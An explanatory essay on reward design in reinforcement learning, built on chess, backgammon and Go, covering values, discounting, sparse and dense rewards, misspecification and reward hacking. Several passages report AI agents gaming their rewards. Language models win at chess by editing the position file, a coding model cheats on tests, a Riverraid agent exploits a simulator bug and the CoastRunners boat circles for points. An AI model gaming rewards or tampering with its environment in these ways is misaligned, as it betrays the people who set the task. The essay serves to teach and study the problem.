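# Simple Reward Functions in Games and the Misspecification of Human Goals

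## Rewards, values and policies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The program tries actions without being shown which are right, and training makes behaviour that received high rewards more likely. Programs that learn this way play chess and Go better than any human. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists uses beyond games, such as controlling the plasma in fusion reactors.

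Whoever sets up the training has to supply the reward. For chess, the reward can be written in one line, because a player wants to win and the rules determine who has won. Most of what people want from a machine outside a game can't be specified in even a thousand lines, and a program trained on an incomplete specification can score well while doing something nobody wanted. The designer therefore has to decide when it is better to reward only the result and when the specification must include more.

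### One game of chess

Suppose a program plays White, captures Black's queen for nothing on move 20 and gives checkmate on move 35. The program is the *agent*, a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Everything outside it, including the opponent, is the *environment*. A *state* is the situation at a given moment, here the position on the board plus a few facts the board doesn't show, such as whether a player may still castle. An *action* here is a legal move, and an *episode* is the whole game.

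The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. In chess, a policy can fix a single move for each position or assign a probability to each legal move. Chess has far too many positions to list the policy in full, so a neural network usually represents it. The standard example is AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) describes how the network takes in a position and outputs a probability for every move, which the program then uses as a starting point for searching ahead.

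A *reward function* is a rule that assigns a number, called the *reward*, to each state or step. The lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) give the whole function for chess in one sentence: 1 for every winning state, −1 for every losing state, and 0 for every other position. The notes leave out draws, which AlphaZero's designers scored as 0. Our game therefore produces thirty-four zeros and then a 1. Capturing the queen earns 0, the same as a quiet pawn move.

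The *return* is the total reward over an episode. If r₁ is the reward after White's first move, r₂ the reward after the second and so on, the return of this game is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γ³⁴r₃₅

where γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for having one. With γ below 1 the sum stays finite even if the episode never ends, and the agent has a reason to reach its goal sooner. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies 15 steps away counts for 0.99¹⁵, or 0.86, and one that lies 17 steps away counts for 0.84. At γ = 0 only the very next reward counts, which would leave a chess program with nothing to go on until the game was one move from its end.

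Chess games end, so a designer can set γ to 1, which makes the return equal to the result (1, 0 or −1). Setting γ below 1 can change what the agent ought to do. With γ = 0.99, a certain win 100 moves away is worth 0.37, while an even chance of winning in 10 moves, with a draw otherwise, is worth 0.45. The discounted agent should therefore gamble, although a player who only wants to win should choose the certain win.

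### The queen is worth nothing and nearly everything

The *value* of a state is the return an agent can expect from that state if it follows a given policy. In symbols, V(s) = E[G | s, π], where s is the state, π is the policy, E is an average over everything that might happen next, and G is now the return counted from s.

After move 20 White is a queen up. The reward for being there is 0. For the value, a rough estimate is available from the way chess players already talk about such positions. Chess engines measure an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and by the usual count a queen is worth nine pawns. The chess site Lichess converts engine scores into chances of winning, and a contributor to the forum thread *Show expected result, not only centi-pawns in analysis* quotes its formula, which simplifies to

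win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c))

for an advantage of c centipawns. With c = 900 that comes to 96.5 per cent. Ignoring draws, the expected result is 0.965 × 1 + 0.035 × (−1) = 0.93. So the position has a reward of 0 and a value of about 0.93, on a scale that stops at 1.

Unlike the reward, the value of a position depends on who is playing. If White's policy is to move at random, the extra queen is worth much less, because random moves will probably give it back and are unlikely to find a checkmate. The reward for the position is still 0. The designer specifies the rewards, but the values have to be estimated. In AlphaZero, the network that outputs move probabilities also outputs a number between −1 and 1 that predicts the result of the game. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the program trains by playing games to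 the end, scoring the final positions by the rules, and adjusting the network to reduce the difference between the predicted and actual results.

Value also differs from a count of the pieces. Lichess points out that losing 300 centipawns in an equal position is a major blunder, while the same loss in a game already won makes almost no difference. By its formula, the loss lowers a player's winning chances from 50 to 25 per cent in an equal position, but only from 96.5 to 90 per cent when the player is a queen up.

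The rewards are all 0 until the last move, so during the game the agent has to use values to choose its moves. This is how a program trained only on results can learn to give up its queen when that wins. According to Van Roy, the player cares about protecting the queen only insofar as it helps to win. Winning is a *terminal goal*, wanted for its own sake, and keeping the queen is an *instrumental goal*, wanted as a means. A designer who rewards a state because it is a useful step towards something good has mistaken an instrumental goal for a terminal one, an error known as *conflation*.

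### Outcome-based and dense rewards

A reward that depends only on the final result is *outcome-based*. The chess reward is also *sparse*, because nearly every step gives 0. A *dense* reward is nonzero at many steps. For example, a designer could add 0.01 for each pawn's worth of captured material, so move 20 would immediately earn 0.09.

An untrained agent that loses a sixty-move game receives a single reward of −1, with no indication of which move lost the game. *Reward shaping* means adding rewards for apparent progress to speed up learning, and the speedup can be large.

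Developers of language models face the same choice when they train a model to solve problems by writing out its reasoning. *VeriGate* (2026) contrasts outcome rewards, which give the whole attempt one score, typically based on whether the final answer is correct, with process rewards, which score each step of the reasoning. An outcome reward is hard to cheat if the answer-checker is trustworthy, but it doesn't show which steps helped. Process rewards provide that information, but they come from a second learned model, which can be biased or exploited.

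A dense reward can also be direct, because how often a reward comes is separate from how well it matches what somebody wants. If a robot's owner wants empty cans off the floor, a reward of 1 per can comes often and is still a reward for what the owner wants.

### True and proxy rewards

The *true reward* is the function that would express what people want, and the *proxy reward* is the imperfect one the agent trains on. Outside games, nobody has written down the true reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an unobserved quantity for which developers substitute human ratings, ratings by another AI system, or automatic checks.

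*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes that a reward function should count as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward across the states and actions that some baseline policy encounters. Such a function tracks the true reward reasonably well for ordinary behaviour, but the test does not establish how well it does so for behaviour that the baseline policy never shows.

Whether a reward is a proxy also depends on whose goals it is meant to serve. For someone who wants a program that wins, 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss is the true reward. For a coach who wants an instructive opponent for a nine-year-old, the same reward is a poor proxy, because the best policy under it beats the child every time. A reward based on outcomes is therefore not automatically the true reward. Wang and colleagues give another example, in which an evaluator that checks only final answers can give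 a valid mathematical proof and a fabricated argument the same score.

### A faulty reward is not yet a hacked one

*Reward misspecification* is a difference between the proxy reward and the true reward that changes which behaviour ranks as best. Suppose a designer wants a chess program to follow the usual rewards of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Doubling these numbers, for example, leaves every ranking unchanged, but replacing them with a football league's 3, 1 and 0 changes some rankings. If White can either force a draw or launch an attack that wins 40 per cent of the time and loses the rest, the attack's expected reward under the chess numbers is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, less than the 0 for a draw. Under the football numbers it is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, more than the 1 for a draw. The football reward is therefore misspecified, even though it still ranks a win above a draw and a draw above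 a loss.

*Reward hacking*, or *specification gaming*, is behaviour that exploits a misspecified reward function, scoring well on the proxy reward and badly on the true one. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, also distinguish the fault in the reward function from the agent's exploitation of it. Van Roy illustrates both with King Midas, who wishes that everything he touches may turn to gold and loses his food, his water and his daughter. The wording of the wish is the misspecification, and the genie's thorough execution of it is the hacking. If the genie had never granted the wish, it would still have been misspecified, but there would have been no hacking and the king would not have lost his daughter.

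A reward function can be faulty without any hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A robot can clean or skip each of three rooms in a house: an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner cares equally about all three, so the true reward is 1 per room cleaned. One proxy reward omits the kitchen, and a worse one covers only the attic.

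| Rooms cleaned | True reward | Proxy without the kitchen | Proxy with only the attic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The proxy without the kitchen is misspecified because it gives a house that is clean except for the kitchen the same reward as a fully clean house. The robot may leave the kitchen alone, but it can't exploit this proxy, because no change in its cleaning that raises the proxy lowers the true reward. It can exploit the attic-only proxy, which ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have the two rooms clean. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy *hackable* when it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Exploitation in the same house might look like an example from Dharna and colleagues, in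 which a robot rewarded for minimizing visible clutter hides things under the tables.

The kitchen example works only because the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. It fails if the robot can clean a room with some probability. A robot that always cleans the attic and nothing else gets a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. One that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten gets a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may use any randomized policy, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards is constant.

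A proxy is hackable if some change of policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that this label doesn't settle whether the policy that training produces does good or harm. Finding that out requires training an agent and observing what it does. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) deliberately built nine faulty rewards, and in four cases the true reward did not drop. One of the four used the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies over a river and shoots at enemies. The true reward was the game score. The proxy rewarded staying alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, even though the game gives points for shooting. Agents with larger neural networks flew better, survived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints, so the score held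 up. In this case, more *optimization pressure* (how hard and how competently an agent or a training process pushes a score upwards) did not lower the true reward.

Some agents, however, found a simulator bug that halts the plane at the start of the level while the game keeps running. The halted plane never shoots, crashes or passes a checkpoint, but it earns a high proxy reward. These agents had the same reward function as the ones that flew well. Proxy reward alone would not have been enough to tell the two groups apart, which is a good reason to follow the advice in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) to record measures of the real task separately from the training reward.

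## Why rewarding only the win works in chess

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, advise designers to reward a chess program for winning, not for taking pieces or controlling the centre of the board. They warn that a program rewarded for captures might find a way to make them and still lose the game. They think a reward should express what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it.

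A chess program rewarded only for winning can still start with some knowledge of the game, such as that a queen is worth more than a pawn. Without that knowledge, it will lose many games before learning it. Sutton and Barto would put the knowledge in the program's initial policy or its initial estimates of value, because training can correct those. If the designer starts the program off with a queen at nine pawns and the right figure is ten, the results of games will push the estimate up. Training doesn't correct the reward, so if the designer rewards the program for taking queens, it will keep taking them no matter how many games it loses as a result.

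### The price of a queen

Suppose White can give up the queen for an attack that wins 90 per cent of the time, or play a quiet move that wins 60 per cent of the time. Ignoring draws, the expected rewards are

sacrifice: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

quiet move: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2

so an agent trained on results should give up the queen. Now let the designer add a bonus of b for each pawn's worth of material won, and subtract b for each pawn's worth lost. The queen counts as 9, and for simplicity no other material changes hands.

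| Bonus b | Sacrifice (0.8 − 9b) | Quiet move | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | sacrifice |
| 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.20 | sacrifice |
| 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.20 | sacrifice |
| 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.20 | quiet move |

The agent refuses the sacrifice when 9b exceeds 0.6, that is, when b is above about 0.067. It then lowers its chance of winning by 30 percentage points to keep a piece.

A bonus of 0.05 does no harm in this table only because the sacrifice is so good. Raising the probability of winning by p raises the expected reward by 2p, since it turns losses worth −1 into wins worth 1. The agent refuses to give up m pawns' worth of material whenever mb is greater than 2p. With b at 0.05, it rejects every queen sacrifice that gains less than 22.5 percentage points. With b at 0.01, the threshold is 4.5 points, which is still a large difference in a game between strong players. Shrinking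 the bonus makes these errors rarer, but only setting b to 0 removes them.

The bonus also distorts decisions about captures. At b = 0.1, taking a free rook earns 0.5, so the agent should take it unless doing so lowers its winning chances by more than 25 percentage points. An agent that gets 21 pawns' worth ahead and then walks into checkmate collects 2.1 − 1 = 1.1, which is more than the 1 it would get for winning with material level. Such a game would be absurd, but Sutton and Barto warn about this kind of failure.

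A further difficulty is that no fixed value for a piece is right in every position. Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026), in *PAWN*, define a piece's value as a chess engine's evaluation of the position minus its evaluation of the same position with the piece removed. They trained a neural network to predict this difference and compared two positions in which Black has a bishop on the same square. The network's estimate is 453 centipawns when a wall of White pawns blocks the bishop, and 950 when the bishop has an open diagonal and takes part in an attack. The network's average error is about 65 centipawns, far too small to explain the gap.

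### Learning piece values from results

If the designer doesn't tell the program what a queen is worth, the program has to work it out from one number at the end of each game. An early and successful way of doing this is *temporal difference learning*. After each move, the program makes a new prediction of the result and adjusts its previous prediction towards it. At the end of the game, it adjusts its last prediction towards the actual result. Over many games, information about results spreads back from final positions to the positions that lead to them.

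For a single output, the rule is

change in w = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) × (∇Yₜ + λ∇Yₜ₋₁ + λ²∇Yₜ₋₂ + …)

Here w is the set of adjustable numbers, or *weights*, in the program's evaluation, Yₜ is the prediction at step t, and α is a small constant that sets the speed of learning. The gradient ∇Yₜ measures how much the prediction would change if each weight changed slightly, so the weights that contributed most to a wrong prediction change most. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly an error affects earlier predictions. At λ = 0 only the latest prediction changes, while at λ = 1 all the earlier ones also change at full strength.

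*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes TD-Gammon, a program that applied this rule to backgammon. It was a neural network that chose moves for both sides and learned from the outcome. Its reward was slightly more detailed than win or lose, because backgammon counts a "gammon", a win in which the loser has taken no pieces off the board, as double. The network therefore predicted four outcomes, an ordinary win or a gammon for either side.

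In one set of experiments, Tesauro gave the network only the number of pieces at each location. It began by playing at random, and its games sometimes lasted thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in human games. Within a few thousand games, it had learned to hit exposed enemy pieces and protect its own. After 200,000 games, the best of these networks played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which was trained on expert games using hand-designed features and won a computer championship in 1989.

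Later versions combined self-play with the hand-designed features, which makes them weaker evidence for learning from nothing but better evidence that learning from game results can correct experts. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point. For 30 years experts had opened with a risky move called slotting after rolling 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1. After TD-Gammon's analysis favoured a different move, a few top players tried it and won tournaments, and slotting virtually disappeared from competition. A designer who had rewarded the program for slotting would have built the experts' mistake into its goal.

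Martin Smith ran the cleanest chess experiment with his supervisor Don Beal. *Temporal Difference Learning in Complex Domains* (Smith, 2000) describes a program that judged a position only by counting the pieces, with one adjustable weight for each type. All five weights started at 1, so at first the program treated a queen for a pawn as an even trade. It looked four half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn), chose at random between equally good moves, and converted its material lead into a probability of winning. In one run, a two-pawn lead came to correspond to a 77 per cent chance of winning.

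Smith ran this five times, with 10,000 games of self-play in each run. In the run he plots, the weights were in the familiar order, with the queen highest, after a few hundred games. He then tested each set of learned values against the beginner's rule of 1, 3, 3, 5 and 9 in a match of 2,000 games, and the learned values scored 58 or 59 per cent every time. Smith cautions that this advantage holds for programs that evaluate only material. A program that also evaluates king safety or pawn structure might need different values.

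Jonathan Baxter, Andrew Tridgell and Lex Weaver used the other method that Sutton and Barto allow, which is to put human knowledge in the starting estimates. *Learning to Play Chess Using Temporal Differences* (2000) describes their program, KnightCap, which began with standard piece values and with zeros for every other feature of a position. They let it play on an internet chess server and learn from the results. In 308 games over three days, its rating rose from 1650, the level of a decent club player, to 2150, the level of a master.

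AlphaZero showed in 2017 how far the approach could go without such a head start. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* describes a program that was given only the rules, started from random play and overtook Stockfish, then a champion engine with a hand-built evaluation, after four hours of training on several thousand specialised chips. In a 100-game match it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. AlphaZero is no longer a leading chess program. Stockfish has since adopted a learned evaluation, and according to Tang and colleagues, Stockfish's original version would be expected to win none of 100 games against the current one.

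AlphaZero has no table of piece values inside it, but researchers can recover one by asking which weights on the pieces best predict the results of its games. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* reports such a table. Here it is beside Smith's, with a pawn set to 1 throughout:

| Source of the values | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner's rule | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Smith's program, looking 3 half-moves ahead | 1.75 | 2.31 | 3.88 | 8.08 |
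| Smith's program, looking 4 half-moves ahead | 2.72 | 3.38 | 4.97 | 11.49 |
| AlphaZero's self-play games | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |

The two rows for Smith's program use the same reward and learning rule and differ only in search depth, yet the queen is worth about 8 pawns in one and more than 11 in the other. Smith attributes this to a quirk of fixed-depth search, which tends to favour one side or the other depending on who moves last. We should also expect such a difference if a queen's worth is a value rather than a reward, because values depend on who is playing.

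Piece values also depend on the rules. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* tested variants in which pawns could move backwards or sideways, and the piece values it recovered looked quite different. A designer who rewards material would have to set new values for each variant before anyone had played it well. A reward for winning needs no revision. It also carries over to Go, for which no scientist ever found successful hand-written rules of thumb, as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out.

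### A simple reward and a complicated player

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) tests whether AlphaZero learned concepts subtler than piece values. The researchers took about 100,000 positions from human games and recorded the activity inside AlphaZero's network for each one. They then tested whether a linear formula could use that activity to detect human chess concepts, such as whether the opponent threatens checkmate or whether a player can capture the enemy queen. For many concepts it could, and its accuracy rose steeply as AlphaZero trained. With activity from halfway through the network, the formula could account for more than three quarters of the variation in Stockfish's overall score, although AlphaZero had never been given a Stockfish score.

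A successful formula shows that the network contains the information. As the researchers acknowledge, this doesn't prove that the network uses the information, because the formula could be picking up something that merely correlates with the concept. But the difference in material is easiest to read in the early layers of the trained network and much harder in the later ones, which suggests that the network does use it. The researchers think the network computes it as an intermediate step, then moves on to other computations. If that's right, AlphaZero treats material roughly as a good player does, as a consideration in judging who will win.

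So a short reward function can produce complicated judgement. The complexity comes from the rules of chess and from millions of positions in which one move led to a win and another didn't. The reward only determines which result the program learns to pursue. If a programmer reversed the reward's sign, the same training should produce a program that is expert at getting checkmated and evaluates positions in equally complex ways.

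The one-line reward depends on several properties of chess, so a short reward won't necessarily work for other tasks that require complicated judgement. Each property is easiest to see by imagining chess without it.

### What the one-line reward depends on

Rewarding only the win works partly because a computer can play games quickly, and an agent that learns only from final results needs a lot of them. *TD-Gammon*, an MIT course note, reports that the program trained on 1.5 million games. Even the 200,000 games behind Tesauro's knowledge-free network would have taken 548 years at one game a day. Tesauro saw the need for so many games as the obstacle to using his method elsewhere. A computer can simulate a backgammon board perfectly and generate unlimited games, but someone who trains a program to trade shares has only a fixed amount of market history. KnightCap needed only 308 games, but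 it started with the piece values that Smith's program had to discover.

The agent also needs opponents of about its own strength. If a beginner plays only against Stockfish, every game ends in −1 whatever the beginner does, so the results carry no information about which moves were better. The same is true if the opponent always loses. Self-play solves this problem because the opponent improves at the same rate as the agent.

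A program learns little from games between equal opponents if both play very badly. Smith tried to learn piece values from games in which both sides moved at random, and after 10,000 games the weights were still meaningless. He also tried a very shallow search, which learned slowly and erratically. His explanation is that a player who won material couldn't reliably turn it into a win, so winning material hardly affected the result. Self-play has another weakness in games without dice, because two copies of one program can settle into a narrow range of positions and never reach the ones where their strategy fails. Baxter and colleagues chose internet opponents partly to avoid this. But a sudden improvement in KnightCap's position against a human might only mean that the human had blundered, so they made KnightCap ignore such improvements unless it had predicted the opponent's move.

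A less obvious requirement is a closed set of legal moves. AlphaZero's network assigns probabilities to 73 kinds of move from each of 64 squares, or 4,672 possibilities, and the program considers only those that the rules allow in the current position. The agent can't put a captured rook back on the board, because no output corresponds to doing so. If the designer instead let the agent run any command on the computer that hosts the game, the reward would still be 1 for a win, but the agent could win by editing the file that stores the position. Language models playing chess have done this. The short reward function works only because the rules already exclude the ways of winning that the designer would object to, so the designer doesn't have to anticipate them.

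Rewarding only the win also requires a result that can be checked. *Reinforcement Learning and Its Relationship to Supervised Learning* gives master-level chess and the control of a national power grid as examples of tasks that few or no people know how to perform but that people can score. A few lines of code can recognise checkmate, but someone who scores the control of a power grid has to decide how much extra cost is justified to avoid a blackout and who should lose power if one happens.

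If chess had no checkable result, and a panel instead stopped every game at move 20 and awarded the point to whoever seemed to be ahead, the agent would learn to look good to the panel at move 20. Unsound attacks that take 25 moves to collapse would be rewarded. A mild version of this occurs in real training. In the AlphaZero runs that *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* analyses, a player in 80 per cent of the games resigned once the network put its expected score at 5 per cent or less, so the network's estimate replaced the actual result. The researchers had the other 20 per cent played to the end, which would reveal a wrong estimate if a player saved a position the network had judged hopeless.

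Finally, people have to agree on the goal. Tournament players agree that checkmate is good for the side that delivers it, even though they may disagree about almost everything else in a position. This agreement is so complete that it's easy to overlook, and it exists because people invented the goal when they made the rules of chess.

### Goals that people make up

The philosopher Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but accepts the rules against this because without them there would be no golf. On this account, nobody has to discover what counts as success in chess, because whoever made the rules decided it, just as they decided how the knight moves. A person who doesn't care about checkmate is not playing chess, which is different from being mistaken about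 it.

C. Thi Nguyen builds on Suits in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), arguing that a game designer gives players a goal as well as obstacles, and that players can take up the goal for an hour and then drop it. For that hour they know exactly what they are trying to do and how well they did it, which is part of the pleasure. Nguyen also points out that many people try to win because they enjoy the struggle, and don't much care about having won. Someone who plays chess with a friend on Friday evenings tries to win each game, but might be sorry to win every game for a year. A reward of 1 for a win therefore completely captures the goal within the game, but very little of why the two friends play.

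Nguyen worries about people carrying this clarity into the rest of life. He uses the term *value capture* for when someone with rich and partly unformed values encounters a simplified, usually numerical version of them and lets that version replace them. For example, people buy a step counter to get healthier and end up caring about steps, and students who came to university to understand something end up caring about their grade average. Nguyen argues from examples rather than measurements, so he leaves open how common the problem is, but the examples are easy to recognise.

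A reward function for an agent outside a game is a similar simplification, but the designer's own goals need not change. In value capture, a person's goals narrow to fit the number. A designer who trains an agent to maximise steps still wants people to be healthy, and can see from the result that something has gone wrong, unless the designer has also started to care about the step count.

### Slack moves

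Even in a game, people may care about more than the result. An agent that gets 1 for any win gets the same reward for checkmate in 3 moves as for checkmate in 40, and the same for winning at Go by 50 points as by half a point. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (Schmidt, Moran and colleagues, 2020) notes that programs trained this way often play clearly inferior moves once they are winning, and calls these *slack moves*.

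If the designer wants only wins, slack moves would be harmless with perfect value estimates, but real estimates are approximate. A network may rate two moves at 0.99 when one wins at once and the other requires 60 more accurate moves, each with a small chance of error. Schmidt and colleagues report that an advantage is occasionally lost this way, changing the result.

They studied the problem in a miniature game with two kings on a board 3 squares wide and 9 long. A player wins by reaching the far end or capturing the other king, and a game that lasts 180 half-moves is a draw. The game is small enough for a computer to play perfectly, so they could test each agent against a perfect opponent. Agents trained only on the result took a long time to unlearn moves that let winning games run out into draws, which was a failure even by the measure used to train them. At the end of training, these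 agents still didn't put up the best resistance when they were losing, but the test gave credit for losing slowly and their training hadn't.

An obvious fix is to reward speed. Discounting already does this, but it can make an agent prefer a gamble on a quick win to a certain slow one, as in the earlier example with γ = 0.99. Schmidt and colleagues tried a reward that falls linearly from 1 for an instant win to 0 for a game that reaches the time limit, while the penalty for losing shrinks from −1 to 0 in the same way. Agents with this reward learned perfect play quickly. Perfect play in their miniature game always leads to a definite result, so a strong player rarely has to choose between safety and speed. In a game with more uncertainty and a limit of 180 half-moves, a certain win in 120 half-moves would earn 1 − 120/180 = 0.33. A risky attack that ends the game in 20 half-moves, with a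 70 per cent chance of winning and a 30 per cent chance of losing, would earn an average of (0.7 − 0.3) × 0.89 = 0.36. The agent should therefore choose the attack and lose three in ten games that it could have won.

Rewarding the margin of victory has the same drawback. Suppose a Go program gets 1 + km for winning by m points and −1 for losing, with k = 0.01. A cautious line that wins by one point 95 per cent of the time is worth 0.95 × 1.01 − 0.05 = 0.91. A greedy line that wins by 40 points 85 per cent of the time is worth 0.85 × 1.40 − 0.15 = 1.04, so the program would choose it even though it wins less often. A smaller k would make the program take fewer risks but would also reduce the penalty for slack moves. The Go program KataGo uses a similar bonus, with a curve that its developer adjusted by hand until it worked well.

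SAI, another Go program, keeps the reward for winning but gives the losing side imaginary extra points, so the leader has to extend the lead to stay ahead. This avoids the need for a formula for rewarding the margin, but it rewards winning a slightly different game. A player who is 5 points ahead and has to overcome a handicap of 8 has a reason to take risks that the real score doesn't justify.

Schmidt and colleagues wanted a method that didn't require anyone to choose such numbers. The designer only has to rank the possible outcomes, for example a fast win above a slow win, then a draw, a slow loss and a fast loss. The reward for a game is the fraction of recent training games with a worse outcome. If a win in 15 moves beats 80 per cent of recent outcomes, it earns 0.8. After a slow start, when it had no earlier games for comparison, the agent learned to play the miniature game perfectly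 in about the same time as the standard method. Since the reward for a given outcome changes as the agent improves, the network has to predict how the game will end and how many moves that will take, instead of predicting the reward directly.

A ranking, however, doesn't determine how much risk of defeat a player should accept to win faster. In this method, that depends on which outcomes were common in recent games. If nearly all of those games were quick wins, a slow win would beat very few of them and earn barely more than a loss, although most players would consider the gap between winning and losing the largest. Schmidt and colleagues saw this and offered a version with an extra bonus for winning, whose size the designer has to choose. This version learned faster at first, then stalled for a while before reaching perfect play.

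## Adding rewards for progress

In the late 1990s Jette Randløv, a doctoral student in Copenhagen, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle. The only reward was −1 for falling over. At each step the agent received the tilt of the bicycle and the angle of the handlebars, and chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to lean. The longest of the first 151 rides covered 7 metres, according to *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?") (Randløv, 1998). After about 500 falls, the agent could stay upright for 1,000 seconds, which Randløv's *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning* equates to a ride of 2.8 kilometres.

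A penalty for falling was enough because beginners fall constantly, so every attempt provided some information. Suppose Randløv had instead wanted the bicycle to reach a spot a kilometre away, and had rewarded only arrival. An agent that falls within 7 metres would never have arrived, so every attempt would have earned 0 and training would have had nothing to reinforce.

Designers usually deal with this by adding rewards for progress. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found the practice in 13 of 19 papers on self-driving cars.

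### When success almost never happens

In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the added rewards help. Their model solves puzzles by generating a video of the solution. In Maze, it must draw a path to the exit without crossing walls. In FlowFree, it must join dots of the same colour with paths that fill the grid and never overlap, and in Sokoban, it must push boxes onto marked squares. A program checks each video against the rules. The researchers first trained the model to imitate correct solutions, then continued with reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

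| Training | Maze | FlowFree | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 66.1 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Then 1 for a solved puzzle, 0 otherwise | 72.9 | 2.5 | – |
| Then dense rewards | 72.2 | 7.9 | 6.1 |

The all-or-nothing reward improved the model at mazes but not at FlowFree, because of how the training method works. It generates 16 videos for each puzzle and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. If all 16 fail, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from that puzzle. At FlowFree's success rate of 2.4 per cent, about two-thirds of groups would contain no success (0.976¹⁶ = 0.68). The real share is probably higher, because the few successes are likely to be concentrated on the easiest puzzles. In Maze, most groups contain both successes and failures, so training can reinforce the successes.

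The dense reward for FlowFree gives partial credit. The maximum score of 1 is made up of four parts: 0.35 for leaving the original dots in place, 0.30 for connected regions of colour, 0.20 for filling the grid and 0.15 for valid paths between matching dots. Two failed videos can now get different scores, so training can favour the better one. The success rate tripled, but the model still failed more than nine puzzles in ten.

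The dense reward had no advantage in Maze, where a gap of 0.7 points on 1,000 test mazes is well within chance. The model could also exploit the partial credit. When Zhu and colleagues removed their usual penalty for drifting far from its starting behaviour, the model could produce implausible images that satisfied parts of the checker.

A sparse reward sometimes slows learning without making the final agent worse. Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to rotate a crystal until one of its axes of symmetry lined up with an X-ray beam. One version earned rewards for each reduction in the remaining angle, plus 100 for finishing. Another lost 1 per step and earned 100 for finishing. The second version learned more slowly but eventually performed just as well. An untrained agent probably lines up a crystal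 by luck fairly often, since anything within five degrees counts as aligned and a single step can turn the crystal by ten.

Dense rewards could also affect how often a model cheats, but they made a negligible difference in one experiment with a coding model. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) rewarded the model for each test passed instead of only for passing them all, and it performed slightly better.

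### A bicycle and a boat

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) went on to the harder task of riding to a goal, which required the agent to balance and steer at the same time. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote their account of what went wrong. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

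If we assume a reward of 1 for each metre gained and a goal 1,000 metres away, riding straight to the goal earns 1,000, and then the episode ends. On a circle with a radius of 50 metres, the bicycle gets about 100 metres closer to the goal during one half of each lap, which earns about 100, and about 100 metres further away during the other half, which loses nothing. Ten laps earn about as much as reaching the goal, and the bicycle can keep circling to earn more.

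Circling is still a slow way to earn reward. A lap is 314 metres long, so the agent earns about 0.32 per metre, compared with 1 on the straight route. An agent that discounts the future heavily should therefore ride to the goal. Circling gives a higher total only because the rewards stop when the agent arrives. A bonus for arriving wouldn't solve the problem, since an agent with no time limit and no discounting could always do another lap first.

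The best-known example of this kind comes from *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, describe an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. A human player understands that the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress around it. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming that an agent with a high score would also race well.

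The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that it hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the course. It never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20 per cent higher than human players.

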